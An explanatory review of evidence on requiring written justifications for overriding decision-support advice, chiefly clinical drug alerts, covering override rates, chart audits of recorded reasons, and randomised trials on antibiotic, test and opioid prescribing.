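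Writing a reason might also make people more confident. Fildes and Goodwin describe an "illusion of control", in which skill and effort lead forecasters to believe that they can predict random swings. None of these studies measured whether writing a reason has this effect. If it does, the requirement would raise the overconfidence (b in the price model) that it is meant to offset. Challenging people doesn't reliably reduce overconfidence. Fildes and colleagues cite an experiment by Lim and O'Connor in which a challenge from the system left it unchanged.

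### Making people think about AI advice

Recent experiments with AI advice usually separate two errors. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines over-reliance as accepting wrong advice and under-reliance as rejecting right advice. A prompt that makes people more sceptical can reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance. The more accurate the AI, the more easily the increase outweighs the reduction.

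The best-known attempt to force reflection is a 2021 experiment by Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses it as the example of this approach. The 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some had to click to see it, but none had to give a reason. People in these groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately, though they still followed some. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking.

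People who decide before seeing good advice can give it too little weight. Armstrong and Collopy describe another experiment by Lim and O'Connor, in which people made their own forecast and then received a statistical one. They gave their own forecast too much weight, even after seeing evidence that it was less accurate.

Later studies have had mixed results. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance directly, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. They classed the effect of the interventions, which included explanations as well as forced reflection, as positive in seven studies, negative in five and absent or unclear in six. Twenty of the studies used novices, who have less relevant knowledge than a judge or a doctor.

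*Engaging with AI* (2025) compared how often people followed right and wrong suggestions before and after the researchers added various aids. Showing people the AI's confidence made them follow its right suggestions more often and its wrong ones less often. Reflective questions encouraged people to examine the AI's reasoning, but they still tended to follow wrong suggestions.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people checked AI-written plans and drafts for errors, with different prompts to reflect. Most differences in over-reliance between the prompts were too small to distinguish from chance. A prompt about assumptions seemed to improve accuracy, but not uniformly once the researchers accounted for differences between participants.

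Requiring a reason only for overrides could make people think more carefully, or it could lead them to agree with the system to avoid writing one. An experiment can separate these effects by requiring a reason for either decision, as *Think Before You Accept* (2026) does. In its main comparison, 129 students accepted or rejected eight AI suggestions about their writing, and those randomly assigned to one group also briefly justified each choice in writing. Students in that group couldn't avoid the work by agreeing, so the design can't show what happens when only disagreement requires a reason.

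To isolate the effect of explaining an override, researchers would have to compare people who write a reason with people who do an equally tedious task, such as copying a sentence. None of these experiments includes that comparison. Until one does, an agency should assume that a short form works mostly by discouraging overrides. That would explain Goodwin's results even if nobody thought harder, and prompts designed only to make people think have had mixed success.

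## What do clinicians' recorded reasons for overriding alerts show?

Drug alerts have produced far more recorded reasons than any other use of the requirement. Two Saudi hospitals logged 4.2 million overrides in about two and a half years. Doctors override most drug alerts even when they have to give a reason, which seems to contradict the idea that a short form discourages overrides.

### One alert, from order to signature

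*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the software that 36 primary care practices in the Boston area used from 2009 to 2011. Suppose a doctor there prescribes simvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, to a patient who already takes amlodipine for high blood pressure. The software checks the order against the patient's current medicines, using about 5,000 drug-interaction rules. When it finds a match, it interrupts the doctor with a window that names the interaction and often recommends what to do.

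The doctor can cancel the order or override the alert. To override it, she has to pick a reason from a menu: she will monitor the patient, she will change the dose, the patient has taken both drugs before without trouble, no other treatment is suitable, or "Other". She is supposed to explain "Other" in a text box, but doctors left the box empty in 80 of the 98 cases where they chose it, so the software evidently accepts a blank. She can order a follow-up blood test at the same time, and then she signs the prescription.

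This procedure applies to interactions likely to cause serious injury. For life-threatening ones, the software uses a hard stop that prevents the doctor from continuing until she discontinues the interacting drug. For milder ones, it shows a note without interrupting her.

Picking a reason from a menu like this takes a second or two, whereas obeying the alert may mean finding another treatment, so accepting is often more work than overriding. For British immigration officials, overriding is more work than accepting. In the price model, the effort of giving a reason (c) is close to zero for clinicians using such a menu, so the model predicts a high override rate.

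### Alerts that nobody reads

Alert fatigue sets in when staff see so many irrelevant alerts that they stop reading even the important ones. In the Saudi hospitals, the software issued 323 alerts for every 100 medicines doctors ordered for inpatients. About 80% of alerts concerned duplicate drugs. To prescribe nine milligrams of warfarin, a doctor had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could treat each extra tablet as a duplicate. Doctors overrode 95% of the alerts.

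When few alerts are relevant, even a careful doctor will have a high override rate. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses*, checked 382 alerts from a Seoul emergency department against the patients' records. Only 28, or 7%, were relevant to the patient. Doctors overrode 355 alerts, and the reviewers agreed with 340 of those overrides. But the doctors also overrode 15 of the 28 relevant alerts, which is consistent with alert fatigue.

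The Seoul figures probably exaggerate the problem. Park and colleagues chose 20 alerts that doctors often overrode, and the reviewers' agreement about the doctors' responses was only 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But even severe alerts can be wrong. In *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, two pharmacists reviewed 647 alerts, nearly all rated high-severity, and found that 17% had incorrect or unsupported content. For example, 28 warned that products containing very little potassium could cause dangerous potassium levels.

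Prescribers at an Alabama hospital overrode 98.9% of 101,492 drug allergy alerts, according to Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*. Fewer than one in ten alerts concerned the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of all alerts, the patient had received the prescribed drug before.

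The Alabama prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions and 98.9% of the others. The gap would probably have been wider if they had been reading the alerts, because a history of anaphylaxis is a stronger reason to avoid a drug than a history of itching. Masud and colleagues accept that habit may explain many of the overrides. If so, earlier use of a drug is weaker evidence that the alert was needless, since the doctor may have dismissed the same alert without reading it the first time.

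The timing of an alert also matters. For *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) watched staff on three heart wards in London. One alert prompted staff to assess the patient's risk of blood clots, and it returned with every medicine until someone completed the assessment or pressed an override button and gave a reason. Staff overrode it 14 out of 15 times on ward rounds, but only 6 out of 19 times at other moments. On rounds, senior doctors usually made the decisions while junior staff hurried to enter them, so the person who recorded the reason often hadn't made the decision.

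That alert could also cause harm. One prescriber reported sometimes clicking without looking. This person once forgot to press the override button, and the patient's potassium replacement was never ordered.

Most of these alerts, like Kentucky's bail recommendations, are confident only in the sense that they are defaults. A 95% override rate therefore doesn't show that doctors would also dismiss a system that was right nine times out of ten.

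### How many of the overrides were right?

Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies of drug alerts. Override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In most of the studies, pharmacists or doctors had also read patients' charts and judged whether a sample of overrides was appropriate. Between 29.4% and 100% were, depending on the study. The ranges were wide even for one type of alert:

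| Type of alert | Share overridden | Share of overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Drug interaction | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Some of this variation comes from the standard that reviewers applied. Two of the studies covered outpatients in the same three years, yet Nanji and colleagues judged 12% of interaction-alert overrides appropriate, while Slight and colleagues judged 68% appropriate. Reviewers in the same study usually agreed, but they had first worked out their criteria together, so their agreement doesn't show that reviewers at another hospital would agree with them.

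"Appropriate" is also a looser standard than override accuracy. Reviewers compare the decision with guidelines and the patient's chart, but they usually don't know whether cancelling the order would have left the patient better off. Only five of the 23 studies looked at harm to patients, and all five found more of it after inappropriate overrides. Masud and colleagues cite research that found a sixfold increase in risk. So even when most overrides are responses to bad alerts, some of the others can be dangerous.

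The Boston study shows how much the sampling matters. The practices' software generated 24,849 interaction alerts, and prescribers overrode 60% of them. From the prescribers who had received at least 20 alerts, Slight and colleagues took the 62 with the highest override rates and picked eight overrides at random from each. Reviewers judged 338 of these 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks such as sharp falls in blood pressure or heart damage.

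The 68.2% figure therefore describes frequent overriders. Other prescribers might have done better if they overrode alerts only for good reasons. A companion study suggests that the difference may be small. *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* (Cho, Slight and colleagues, 2014) reviewed overrides of kidney alerts in the same practices and years. It found that 28.4% of overrides were appropriate among the most frequent overriders and 31.6% among the rest, although the second group had only 95 overrides.

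Overall, reviewers in that study approved of 29.4% of the kidney alert overrides, less than half the share for interaction alerts in the same practices. An override rate can't show such a difference, and the rate for the kidney alerts was 78%, well within the usual range.

### Comparing the reason with the chart

A recorded reason can be checked if it describes something that would be documented elsewhere, such as a blood test. Slight and colleagues looked for that documentation, and Cho and colleagues looked in the chart for evidence that the override was justified.

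| Reason the prescriber chose | What reviewers looked for | Found |
|---|---|---|
| "Will monitor as recommended" (interaction) | The test, ordered in time | 43 of 121 (36%) |
| "Will adjust dose as recommended" (interaction) | A changed dose, or suitable monitoring | 21 of 35 (60%) |
| "Patient has already tolerated combination" (interaction) | Enough time on the newer drug | 63 of 78 (81%) |
| "Patient has tolerated this drug in the past" (kidney) | Grounds for the override | 58 of 180 (32%) |
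| "New evidence supports therapy of this type" (kidney) | Grounds for the override | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The deadlines for monitoring were mostly generous. A doctor who promised to check a patient's lithium level had 12 weeks to order the test. The first two rows include only overrides that the reviewers had approved, so prescribers did not keep nearly two thirds of their promises to monitor even when the drug combination was acceptable. Across all approved overrides, prescribers took the intended action in 63%. Based on the study's figures, staff physicians did so in about 47% of cases and other prescribers in about 75%, so seniority didn't make the promises more reliable.

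Prescribers chose "Will monitor as recommended", the first reason in the researchers' list, for 44% of the sampled overrides. Some may have picked it because it was listed first, while others probably intended to monitor but forgot. A hospital could distinguish between these explanations by shuffling the order of the reasons, which none of these studies did.

Past tolerance was a better reason for overriding drug-interaction alerts than kidney alerts, perhaps because the two kinds of alert concern different risks. If a patient has taken two drugs together for months without trouble, that is some evidence that they tolerate the combination. But kidney function can decline over time, so a dose that was safe last year may not be safe now.

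Some overrides were right even though the recorded reason was wrong. Reviewers approved eight overrides of kidney-related alerts that physicians had attributed to "new evidence", but their grounds were unrelated to new research. The patient's kidney function was close to the threshold, or the physician had tried a substitute or started with a minimal dose. Similarly, Slight and colleagues found a possible reason in the patient's notes in 70 of 80 cases where Boston prescribers had chosen "Other" and written nothing.

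The Saudi records are an extreme case. Doctors chose "Physician Approved Override" for 43% of overrides, which only restates that a doctor overrode the alert, and "No Overridden Reason Selected" for another 38%. Yet pharmacists who reviewed 307 overrides judged 79% appropriate. The sample weighted rare and common alert types equally, so 79% isn't the hospitals' true average, but the pharmacists also judged most of the common duplicate-drug overrides appropriate. A supervisor who read only the recorded reasons could not have told these doctors from careless ones.

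In Alabama, the most common reason was "Interaction noted, will take precautions", at 43%. None of the nine reasons in the researchers' table mentions earlier use of the drug, although 70% of the alerts were for patients who had received it before. Doctors there told Masud and colleagues informally that they often anticipate a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

Some alerts don't list disagreement as a reason for overriding them. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (2025) reports on an alert that recommended treatment for high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Apart from "Other", every reason for overriding it was a promise to do something, such as repeat the measurement or review the chart. Doctors picked one of these promises in 89% of overrides. A doctor who simply thought the recommendation was wrong had to choose "Other"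 or one of the promises, and some doctors did express disagreement in the free-text comments.

### Scans for blood clots

Zihao Yan and colleagues published a 2017 study of a Boston emergency department where doctors were looking for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lungs. A CT scan can find such a clot, but it exposes the patient to radiation and injected dye. The study could use scan results to judge overrides, whereas whether a drug override was right is usually a matter of opinion.

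The software calculated a Wells score, which estimates the risk of a clot and runs from 0 to 12.5. It recommended a scan for scores above 4. For scores of 4 or below, it recommended a blood test called a D-dimer first, because a low-scoring patient with a normal result is very unlikely to have a clot. Doctors overrode the advice if they scanned a low-scoring patient without the test or despite a normal result.

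| | Scans | Scans that found a clot | Scans per clot found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor followed the advice | 2,404 | 270 (11.2%) | 9 |
| Doctor overrode the advice | 589 | 25 (4.2%) | 24 |

After adjustment for patients' risk, the odds of finding a clot were about half as high when doctors overrode the advice as when they followed it. A comparison of only low-scoring patients gave similar results.

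Part of the gap comes from the comparison itself, because low-scoring patients whose doctors followed the advice had an abnormal blood test, a sign of a possible clot, while most of the overridden cases had no test. The doctors were right about the 25 patients who had clots, but the blood test would probably have flagged those patients too, and it would have spared many of the others a scan. If the doctors had information the system lacked that made the test unnecessary, the scans should have found more clots.

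In 26 cases, the doctor ordered the scan despite a normal test result, and none of these scans found a clot. This is only weak evidence that these overrides were less likely to find clots than overrides in general. Even if their true rate had been 4.2%, the rate for the whole override group, there would have been about a one-in-three chance of finding no clots in 26 scans.

Other studies have found smaller gaps. Radiology Business' *Clinical decision support significantly reduces use of CT for pulmonary embolism* reports that, among hospital inpatients in the same region, scans found clots in 18.3% of cases when doctors followed the software and 14.2% when they overrode it. *Comparing 'clinical hunch' against clinical decision support systems* (2022) reviewed 1,566 patients scanned at another hospital. Scans found a clot in 19% of patients whose doctors had followed the Wells procedure and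 11% of those whose doctors had bypassed a step. They also found one in 15% of patients whose records mentioned no rule or blood test, so doctors who had apparently acted on a hunch still had some success in choosing whom to scan.

The selective-labels problem also affects these percentages, because they leave out cases in which a doctor overrides advice to scan and sends home a patient who has a clot.

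The Boston doctors did not have to justify their overrides. Radiology Business' *When providers follow CDS guidelines, the odds of an acute PE finding* quotes Yan and colleagues, who call the alerts "education-only" and argue that such alerts are unlikely to work if doctors "can simply ignore" them. Yan and colleagues found many poor overrides, but only a trial could show whether requiring a justification would prevent them.

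### Fewer alerts, and AI that chooses them

If most alerts are irrelevant, a hospital may gain more by removing them than by asking for better reasons. Some newer systems use machine learning to flag prescriptions that look unusual for the patient, instead of applying a fixed rule to every pair of drugs. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (2025) reports that a system called MedGuard issued alerts for only 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and that doctors accepted 57% of the alerts. Doctors sometimes accepted an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record, so not every acceptance made the prescription safer.

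*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) describes a similar system, MedAware, at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware generated about a hundredth as many alerts as the hospital's older rules, and its alerts were five times as likely to be clinically relevant. At two Boston hospitals, reviewers judged about 80% of a sample of its alerts clinically valid. These figures don't measure the dangers that a system with fewer alerts may have missed.

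The rarity of alerts may affect acceptance as much as the technology does. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined alerts for patients whose genes make them slow to break down certain painkillers. Only 2,361 alerts appeared in five years. Doctors accepted 63% of them, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66%, with no sign of growing fatigue. Most overrides concerned patients who had taken such painkillers before. For patients who had not, the implied acceptance rate was about 96%.

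AI can also add unnecessary alerts. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (2026) compared an earlier OpenAI model with a standard rule-based checker in intensive care. The model flagged significantly more interactions and had lower specificity, meaning it more often raised an alarm where the checker raised none. The checker can also be wrong, so some of the extra alarms may have been justified.

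Language models can advise on a whole consultation as well as flag pairs of drugs. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes clinics in Nairobi that switched from decision-tree reminders, which handled the variety of cases poorly, to advice from a language model. Clinicians review the advice before making every decision themselves. A menu of five stock reasons would be a poor fit for advice that differs with each patient.

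### Irritated comments

Free-text reasons have proved most useful for finding broken alerts. At Partners HealthCare, the network that ran the Boston practices, a student reading override comments noticed that some were unusually angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues followed this up in *Cranky comments* (2019) and found that the angry doctors' complaints were often justified.

One alert was meant to recommend beta blockers, a type of heart drug, for patients who weren't taking any. It also appeared for patients taking carvedilol, a beta blocker that the drug database had filed under a different class. Doctors overriding the alert wrote "He is on beta blocker!" and "you are stupid". Another alert warned of low potassium whenever the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" instead of a number. After programmers corrected this error, the number of these alerts fell from 977 to 474 a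 week.

Aaron and colleagues then checked every rule with at least ten comments. They read up to 50 comments for each and compared them with the patients' charts and the rule's logic. Of 120 rules, 62 were broken and another 13 left out something important, such as whether a patient took a drug as eye drops. These 75 rules made up 27% of all the alert rules in use. The researchers counted a rule as broken if it had misfired even once, so some faults may have been rare. They did not examine rules with fewer than ten comments, which may also have had faults.

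How often a rule's alerts drew comments was a poor guide to whether the rule was faulty. When the researchers ranked the rules this way, only 8 of the top 20 were faulty, fewer than the 12 or so they would have found by picking 20 at random. Ranking by the share of comments with irritated words or punctuation found 16. A statistical classifier trained on hand-labelled comments found 17, a small gain for the extra work.

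These comments averaged 25 characters, about as short as the Chicago doctors' justifications. They worked better because finding a broken rule takes less information than judging a prescription. A programmer can tell from "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" where to look for the fault, even though a reviewer couldn't use it to decide whether the prescription was sound. The comments are also useful when most doctors write nothing, as long as a few complain about each broken rule.

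However, the complaints are useful only if someone reads them. Wright and colleagues found that many standard override reasons state that the alert was inaccurate, and that some refer the matter to another person, who often can't see the entry. Partners now sends the team that maintains its alerts a daily email containing every comment from the previous 24 hours, with irritated comments highlighted. In *Why do users override alerts?*, Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could summarise a year's worth of comments and suggest improvements for hospitals that have too many to read.

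*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes training clinical AI directly on overrides, treating each as a sign of what the clinician preferred. This would work only where clinicians had considered the recommendation, and an AI trained on the Alabama overrides would mostly learn to ignore allergies.

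## Do required justifications change treatment in randomised trials?

A randomised trial can show whether requiring a reason changes what doctors prescribe, because it compares doctors who have to explain an override with similar doctors who don't. Recorded reasons alone can't show what doctors would have prescribed if nobody had asked. The best-known trial concerns antibiotics for colds, acute bronchitis and influenza. Viruses cause most of these illnesses, so antibiotics rarely help, but they can have side effects and they encourage resistant bacteria.

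### What the prompt asked

Daniella Meeker and colleagues published the trial in 2016. They enrolled 248 clinicians at 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles and taught all of them the prescribing guidelines. They then randomly assigned the practices to none, one, two or all three of these interventions for 18 months. "Suggested alternatives" showed clinicians a list of treatments other than antibiotics. "Peer comparison" was a monthly email that compared each clinician's rate of unnecessary prescriptions with the rates of the best performers. "Accountable justification" prompted clinicians for a written reason.

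*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016) describes how the justification prompt worked in a pilot for the trial. When a clinician ordered an antibiotic for one of these illnesses, an alert summarised the guideline and asked her to justify the prescription in her own words. As in the schemes that Brown and colleagues studied, other clinicians could read her answer in the patient's record. If she left the box blank, a line was added to the record stating that she had given no justification. The alert warned her that her answer would be visible and that a blank would be recorded. Nothing was added if she cancelled the order, so she had to justify prescribing but not the decision not to prescribe.

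The line about a missing justification matters because it also shows colleagues when a clinician gave no reason. Persell and colleagues expected clinicians to follow the guideline more often if colleagues might see them departing from it. Lerner and Tetlock found that people who know their audience's opinion tend to conform to it. That should do little harm here, because the audience's opinion is nearly always right. Nobody measured how often colleagues read the notes.

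### Eighteen points or seven?

The researchers counted prescriptions at 14,753 visits before the interventions and 16,959 visits during them. The last column of the table shows how much further prescribing fell than in the control practices, adjusted for earlier trends and for any other interventions the practice received. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Intervention | Unnecessary prescribing at the start | At month 18 | Fall (points) | Fall beyond control (points) |
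|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 16.0 | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The justification prompt accounts for only part of the 18-point fall in unnecessary prescribing in the practices that used it. Prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control practices, where clinicians saw no prompt. Those clinicians had taken the same course on the guidelines and knew that researchers were watching, and unnecessary prescribing was already declining. If the rate in the justification practices had also fallen by 11 points, it would have dropped to about 12%. It dropped to about 5%, so the prompt prevented roughly seven unnecessary prescriptions per 100 visits, more than half of those that would have remained.

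In *Findings indicate that low-cost interventions could continue to work if adopted long term*, an article for the University of Southern California, Hedt and Gersema mistakenly give the whole fall in prescribing, 16 to 18 percentage points, as the effect of justification and peer comparison relative to the control group. They also write that the two interventions together prevented one unnecessary prescription for every eight patients, which is consistent with the smaller effects, since 7.0 and 5.2 add up to about 12 per 100.

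Peer comparison, which didn't ask anyone for a reason, worked about as well as the justification prompt, and the difference between their estimates is well within the margin of error. Suggested alternatives had an estimated effect of 5.0 points, although this could be due to chance. The trial is good evidence that a public justification reduces unnecessary prescribing, but not that it works better than other forms of social pressure.

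The researchers also checked whether patients who went home without antibiotics came back within 30 days with a possible bacterial infection. The rate was about 0.4% in the control practices and was clearly higher only in practices that had both the justification prompt and peer comparison, at about 1.4%. The extra returns, about one per 100 patients, are a reason to keep watching for harm when a clinic combines the two. However, an antibiotic at the first visit would not necessarily have helped those patients, and the difference may be due to chance because the trial compared several groups.

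### A pilot in which everyone improved

The pilot shows even more clearly why a trial needs a control group. Persell and colleagues randomly assigned 28 clinicians at a single Chicago clinic to the same three interventions, alone or combined. In a year, unnecessary prescribing fell from 22.2% to 4.7% among the 14 who received the justification prompt, but it also fell from 29.4% to 5.9% among the 14 who did not.

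Unnecessary prescribing fell by 23.5 percentage points among clinicians without the prompt and 17.5 among those with it, but the group without the prompt started from a higher rate. Both groups ended at about a fifth of their earlier rate. After adjusting for each clinician's earlier prescribing, the researchers found almost identical odds of an unnecessary prescription with and without the prompt (odds ratio 0.98, where 1 means no difference).

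The prompt may still have an effect. The two groups wrote only 46 unnecessary prescriptions between them during the trial year, so the prompt could have cut the odds of an unnecessary prescription by more than half, more than doubled them, or had any effect in between. The clinicians also worked in the same clinic, and those without the prompt may have heard about it from colleagues. Persell and colleagues suspect that being in a study was enough to change how everyone prescribed. Meeker's trial assigned whole practices to each group, which made it less likely that clinicians without the prompt would hear about it from colleagues.

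Persell and colleagues also checked whether clinicians in the pilot had started avoiding the prompt by recording diagnoses that justify an antibiotic, such as sinusitis. They found no sign of this.

### After the prompts were switched off

Most of the improvement disappeared after the prompts ended, which suggests that writing reasons had not taught doctors to prescribe differently. *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports another year of follow-up in the larger trial, covering 7,489 visits. In the justification practices, unnecessary prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while in the control practices it fell from 14.2% to 11.8%. The gap shrank from about eight percentage points to less than two, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

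In the peer comparison practices, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and remained significantly lower than in the control practices. According to CIDRAP, the researchers suggest that clinicians quickly noticed when the prompts disappeared, whereas the emails may have made careful prescribing part of how clinicians saw themselves.

The prompt may have deterred prescriptions mainly by making them more troublesome, which would explain the rebound. The rebound would also make sense if the prompt made doctors reconsider each prescription without changing their habits. Either way, a hospital that wants the effect has to keep the prompt and accept the risk that staff will eventually stop reading it.

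### Tests that older patients probably don't need

A later trial used the same kind of prompt for two medical tests. In *Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability*, Persell, Petito and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 60 Chicago-area practices with 371 clinicians. Half the practices received only a short course, and the other half also received alerts for 18 months.

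One alert appeared when a doctor ordered a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer, for a man aged 76 or over. At that age, screening often leads to treatment for cancers that would never have caused trouble. Another appeared when a doctor ordered a urine test for a woman aged 65 or over with no specific symptoms. A doctor who went ahead with either test had to write a reason, which appeared in the chart under "Testing Justification". A third alert, for older patients with diabetes whose drugs lowered their blood sugar too far, did not require a reason.

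| What the alert targeted | Written reason? | Rate with alerts | Rate with course only | Adjusted effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSA tests | Yes | 32.0% → 28.5% | 28.2% → 32.4% | −8.7 |
| Urine tests without a recorded indication | Yes | 33.7% → 24.2% | 27.3% → 24.9% | −5.5 |
| Overtreated diabetes | No | 20.0% → 16.7% | 15.9% → 15.9% | −1.4 |

The PSA testing rate fell by 3.5 points in the practices with alerts but rose by about four points in the others, so looking only at the practices with alerts would have understated the effect.

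The two alerts that prompted doctors for a reason had larger effects than the one that didn't. This suggests that the prompt helped, but cancelling a test is easier than changing a drug that a patient already takes, so the difference may have little to do with writing a reason. The testing alerts also described the harms of testing, and the PSA alert stated that most of the health system's primary care doctors rarely or never used the test in such men. Any of these messages could have changed what doctors ordered. Persell and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which alerts that only stated the recommendations had no significant effect, but a simple recommendation reduced PSA testing in a non-randomised study of veterans' clinics in Los Angeles.

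The main urine result may partly reflect better records, as the researchers acknowledge. They counted a test as unnecessary if the doctor had recorded no diagnosis to justify it, so a doctor could improve her figures by recording one and ordering the test anyway. Total urine testing did fall, but only by about one woman in 100.

The trial found no increase in emergency visits for urinary infections. Among patients whose diabetes had been tightly controlled, about one extra patient in 200 later developed very high blood sugar. The diabetes alert required no justification, so the advice itself caused this harm. Eighteen months was too short to show whether fewer PSA tests had led doctors to miss dangerous cancers.

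HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that in the year after the alerts stopped, PSA testing rose again in the practices that had had them, as antibiotic prescribing had done, and the small difference in diabetes treatment vanished. But the rate of urine tests without a recorded indication stayed lower. Perhaps doctors had learned not to order them. They may also have got used to entering a diagnosis, which would be an easier habit to keep than ordering fewer tests.

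### What doctors wrote

In Brown and colleagues' study of short free-text reasons, which included a pilot for this trial, doctors left the box blank in about a third of cases, even though the record then showed that they had given no reason. So for many doctors, the threat to their reputation was not enough to make them spend a few seconds typing. The share of alerts for which doctors wrote a reason ranged from 21% for the tests to 76% for opioids.

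Some of the written reasons confirmed that the alert was right. The three physicians who rated them rejected "cloudy urine with odor" and "preop request from surgeon" as grounds for a urine test. But they accepted "back pain, weight loss, rule out prostate cancer" for a PSA test. That doctor was investigating symptoms, and the guideline is about screening men without symptoms.

The later trial, by Persell and colleagues, could not make this distinction because it counted every PSA test in the age group as overuse unless the man had a history of prostate cancer or was taking certain hormones. A test ordered because of worrying symptoms would have counted as overuse even if the doctor explained why, and dropping that test to avoid the box would have counted as a success. The trial shows that overrides became rarer, but not how many of the abandoned tests patients needed.

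### The same question about opioids

These trials compared doctors who saw an alert and had to write a reason with doctors who saw no alert, so they can't separate the effect of writing from the effect of a reminder. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians Avoid Unsafe Opioid Prescribing*, because their control group also saw the reminder. The reminder appeared whenever a doctor ordered an opioid for a patient with new pain who had not taken one in the past year. In half of the 48 practices, the doctor also had to type a justification. Half of the practices, including some that required justifications, received emails comparing their prescribing with other clinicians'.

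Among 22,616 patients, the share who received an opioid at the first visit was 4.2% in practices with only the reminder, 3.6% where doctors also had to write a reason, 2.6% with the emails and 1.9% with both. After adjustment for differences between practices and health systems, the odds of a prescription were 26% lower with the justification requirement, but the confidence interval ran from 54% lower to 18% higher, making this an imprecise null result. The researchers had planned for a prescribing rate of about 20%, but doctors had already become so cautious that the actual rate was 3%, which left few prescriptions for the prompt to prevent.

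The prompt was also weaker than the one in the antibiotic trial. The committees that controlled the hospitals' software asked the researchers not to add a line to the record when a doctor gave no justification, so doctors could leave out the justification without anyone noticing. Timing may have mattered too. Across all four groups, doctors went ahead with 394 of the 447 prescriptions after seeing the reminder. Kraemer and colleagues suspect that the doctors had made up their minds before placing the order. Lerner and Tetlock's review implies that people asked to explain themselves at that point would defend their decision instead of reconsidering it.

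The emails were associated with 40% lower odds of a prescription, but the estimated effect was the same in the months before the researchers sent the first email, so the result is not clear evidence that peer comparison works. Clinicians may have prescribed less because they knew the emails were coming, or the practices may have differed from the start.

A recent trial shows that prompts can change prescribing without requiring a justification. Edita Music summarises the January 2026 study, which concerned drugs that are risky for older patients, for the American hospital group Mass General Brigham. Messages in the electronic record encouraged doctors to discuss stopping such a drug at one visit and reminded them later. Doctors were 40% more likely to start reducing or stopping a drug when the reminder came at the next visit, and 26% more likely when it came after four weeks. *Electronic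 Health Record Intervention and Deprescribing for Older Adults*, the trial's own report, found no serious adverse events through the reporting system. But the death rate was 3.9% in the group with the four-week reminder, against 1.8% with usual care and 1.4% in the group reminded at the next visit, so safety should be examined closely before that version is copied.

### When the doctor has to call the pharmacy

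A hard stop prevents far more overrides than a text box. Brian Strom and colleagues tested a near-hard stop with 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia, starting in August 2006. The alert warned against combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause dangerous bleeding. A clinician who ordered one drug for a patient taking the other could not continue without calling the pharmacy, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE alerts do more harm than good*. Clinicians in the control group saw an ordinary warning that they could easily dismiss.

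A response counted as "desired" if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) with the near-hard stop and 20 of 148 (13.5%) with the ordinary warning. No justification prompt in these trials had an effect that large.

After six months, the university's ethics board ended the trial because the stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed, the antibiotic for two and warfarin for the other two. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that none of the four came to harm.

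The four patients' delays should be weighed against the benefit, which was also limited to a small number of orders. If clinicians had responded to the near-hard stop as they did to the ordinary warning, about 26 of the 194 alerts would have produced the desired response. The stop therefore changed about 85 orders, with one known delay for every 21 changed. It probably also prevented some bleeding, but the trial was too small to measure that. The delays also show a weakness in the main measure. If a patient needed the antibiotic and didn't get it for three days, the alert would still count as producing the desired response, because nobody had reordered the drug within ten minutes.

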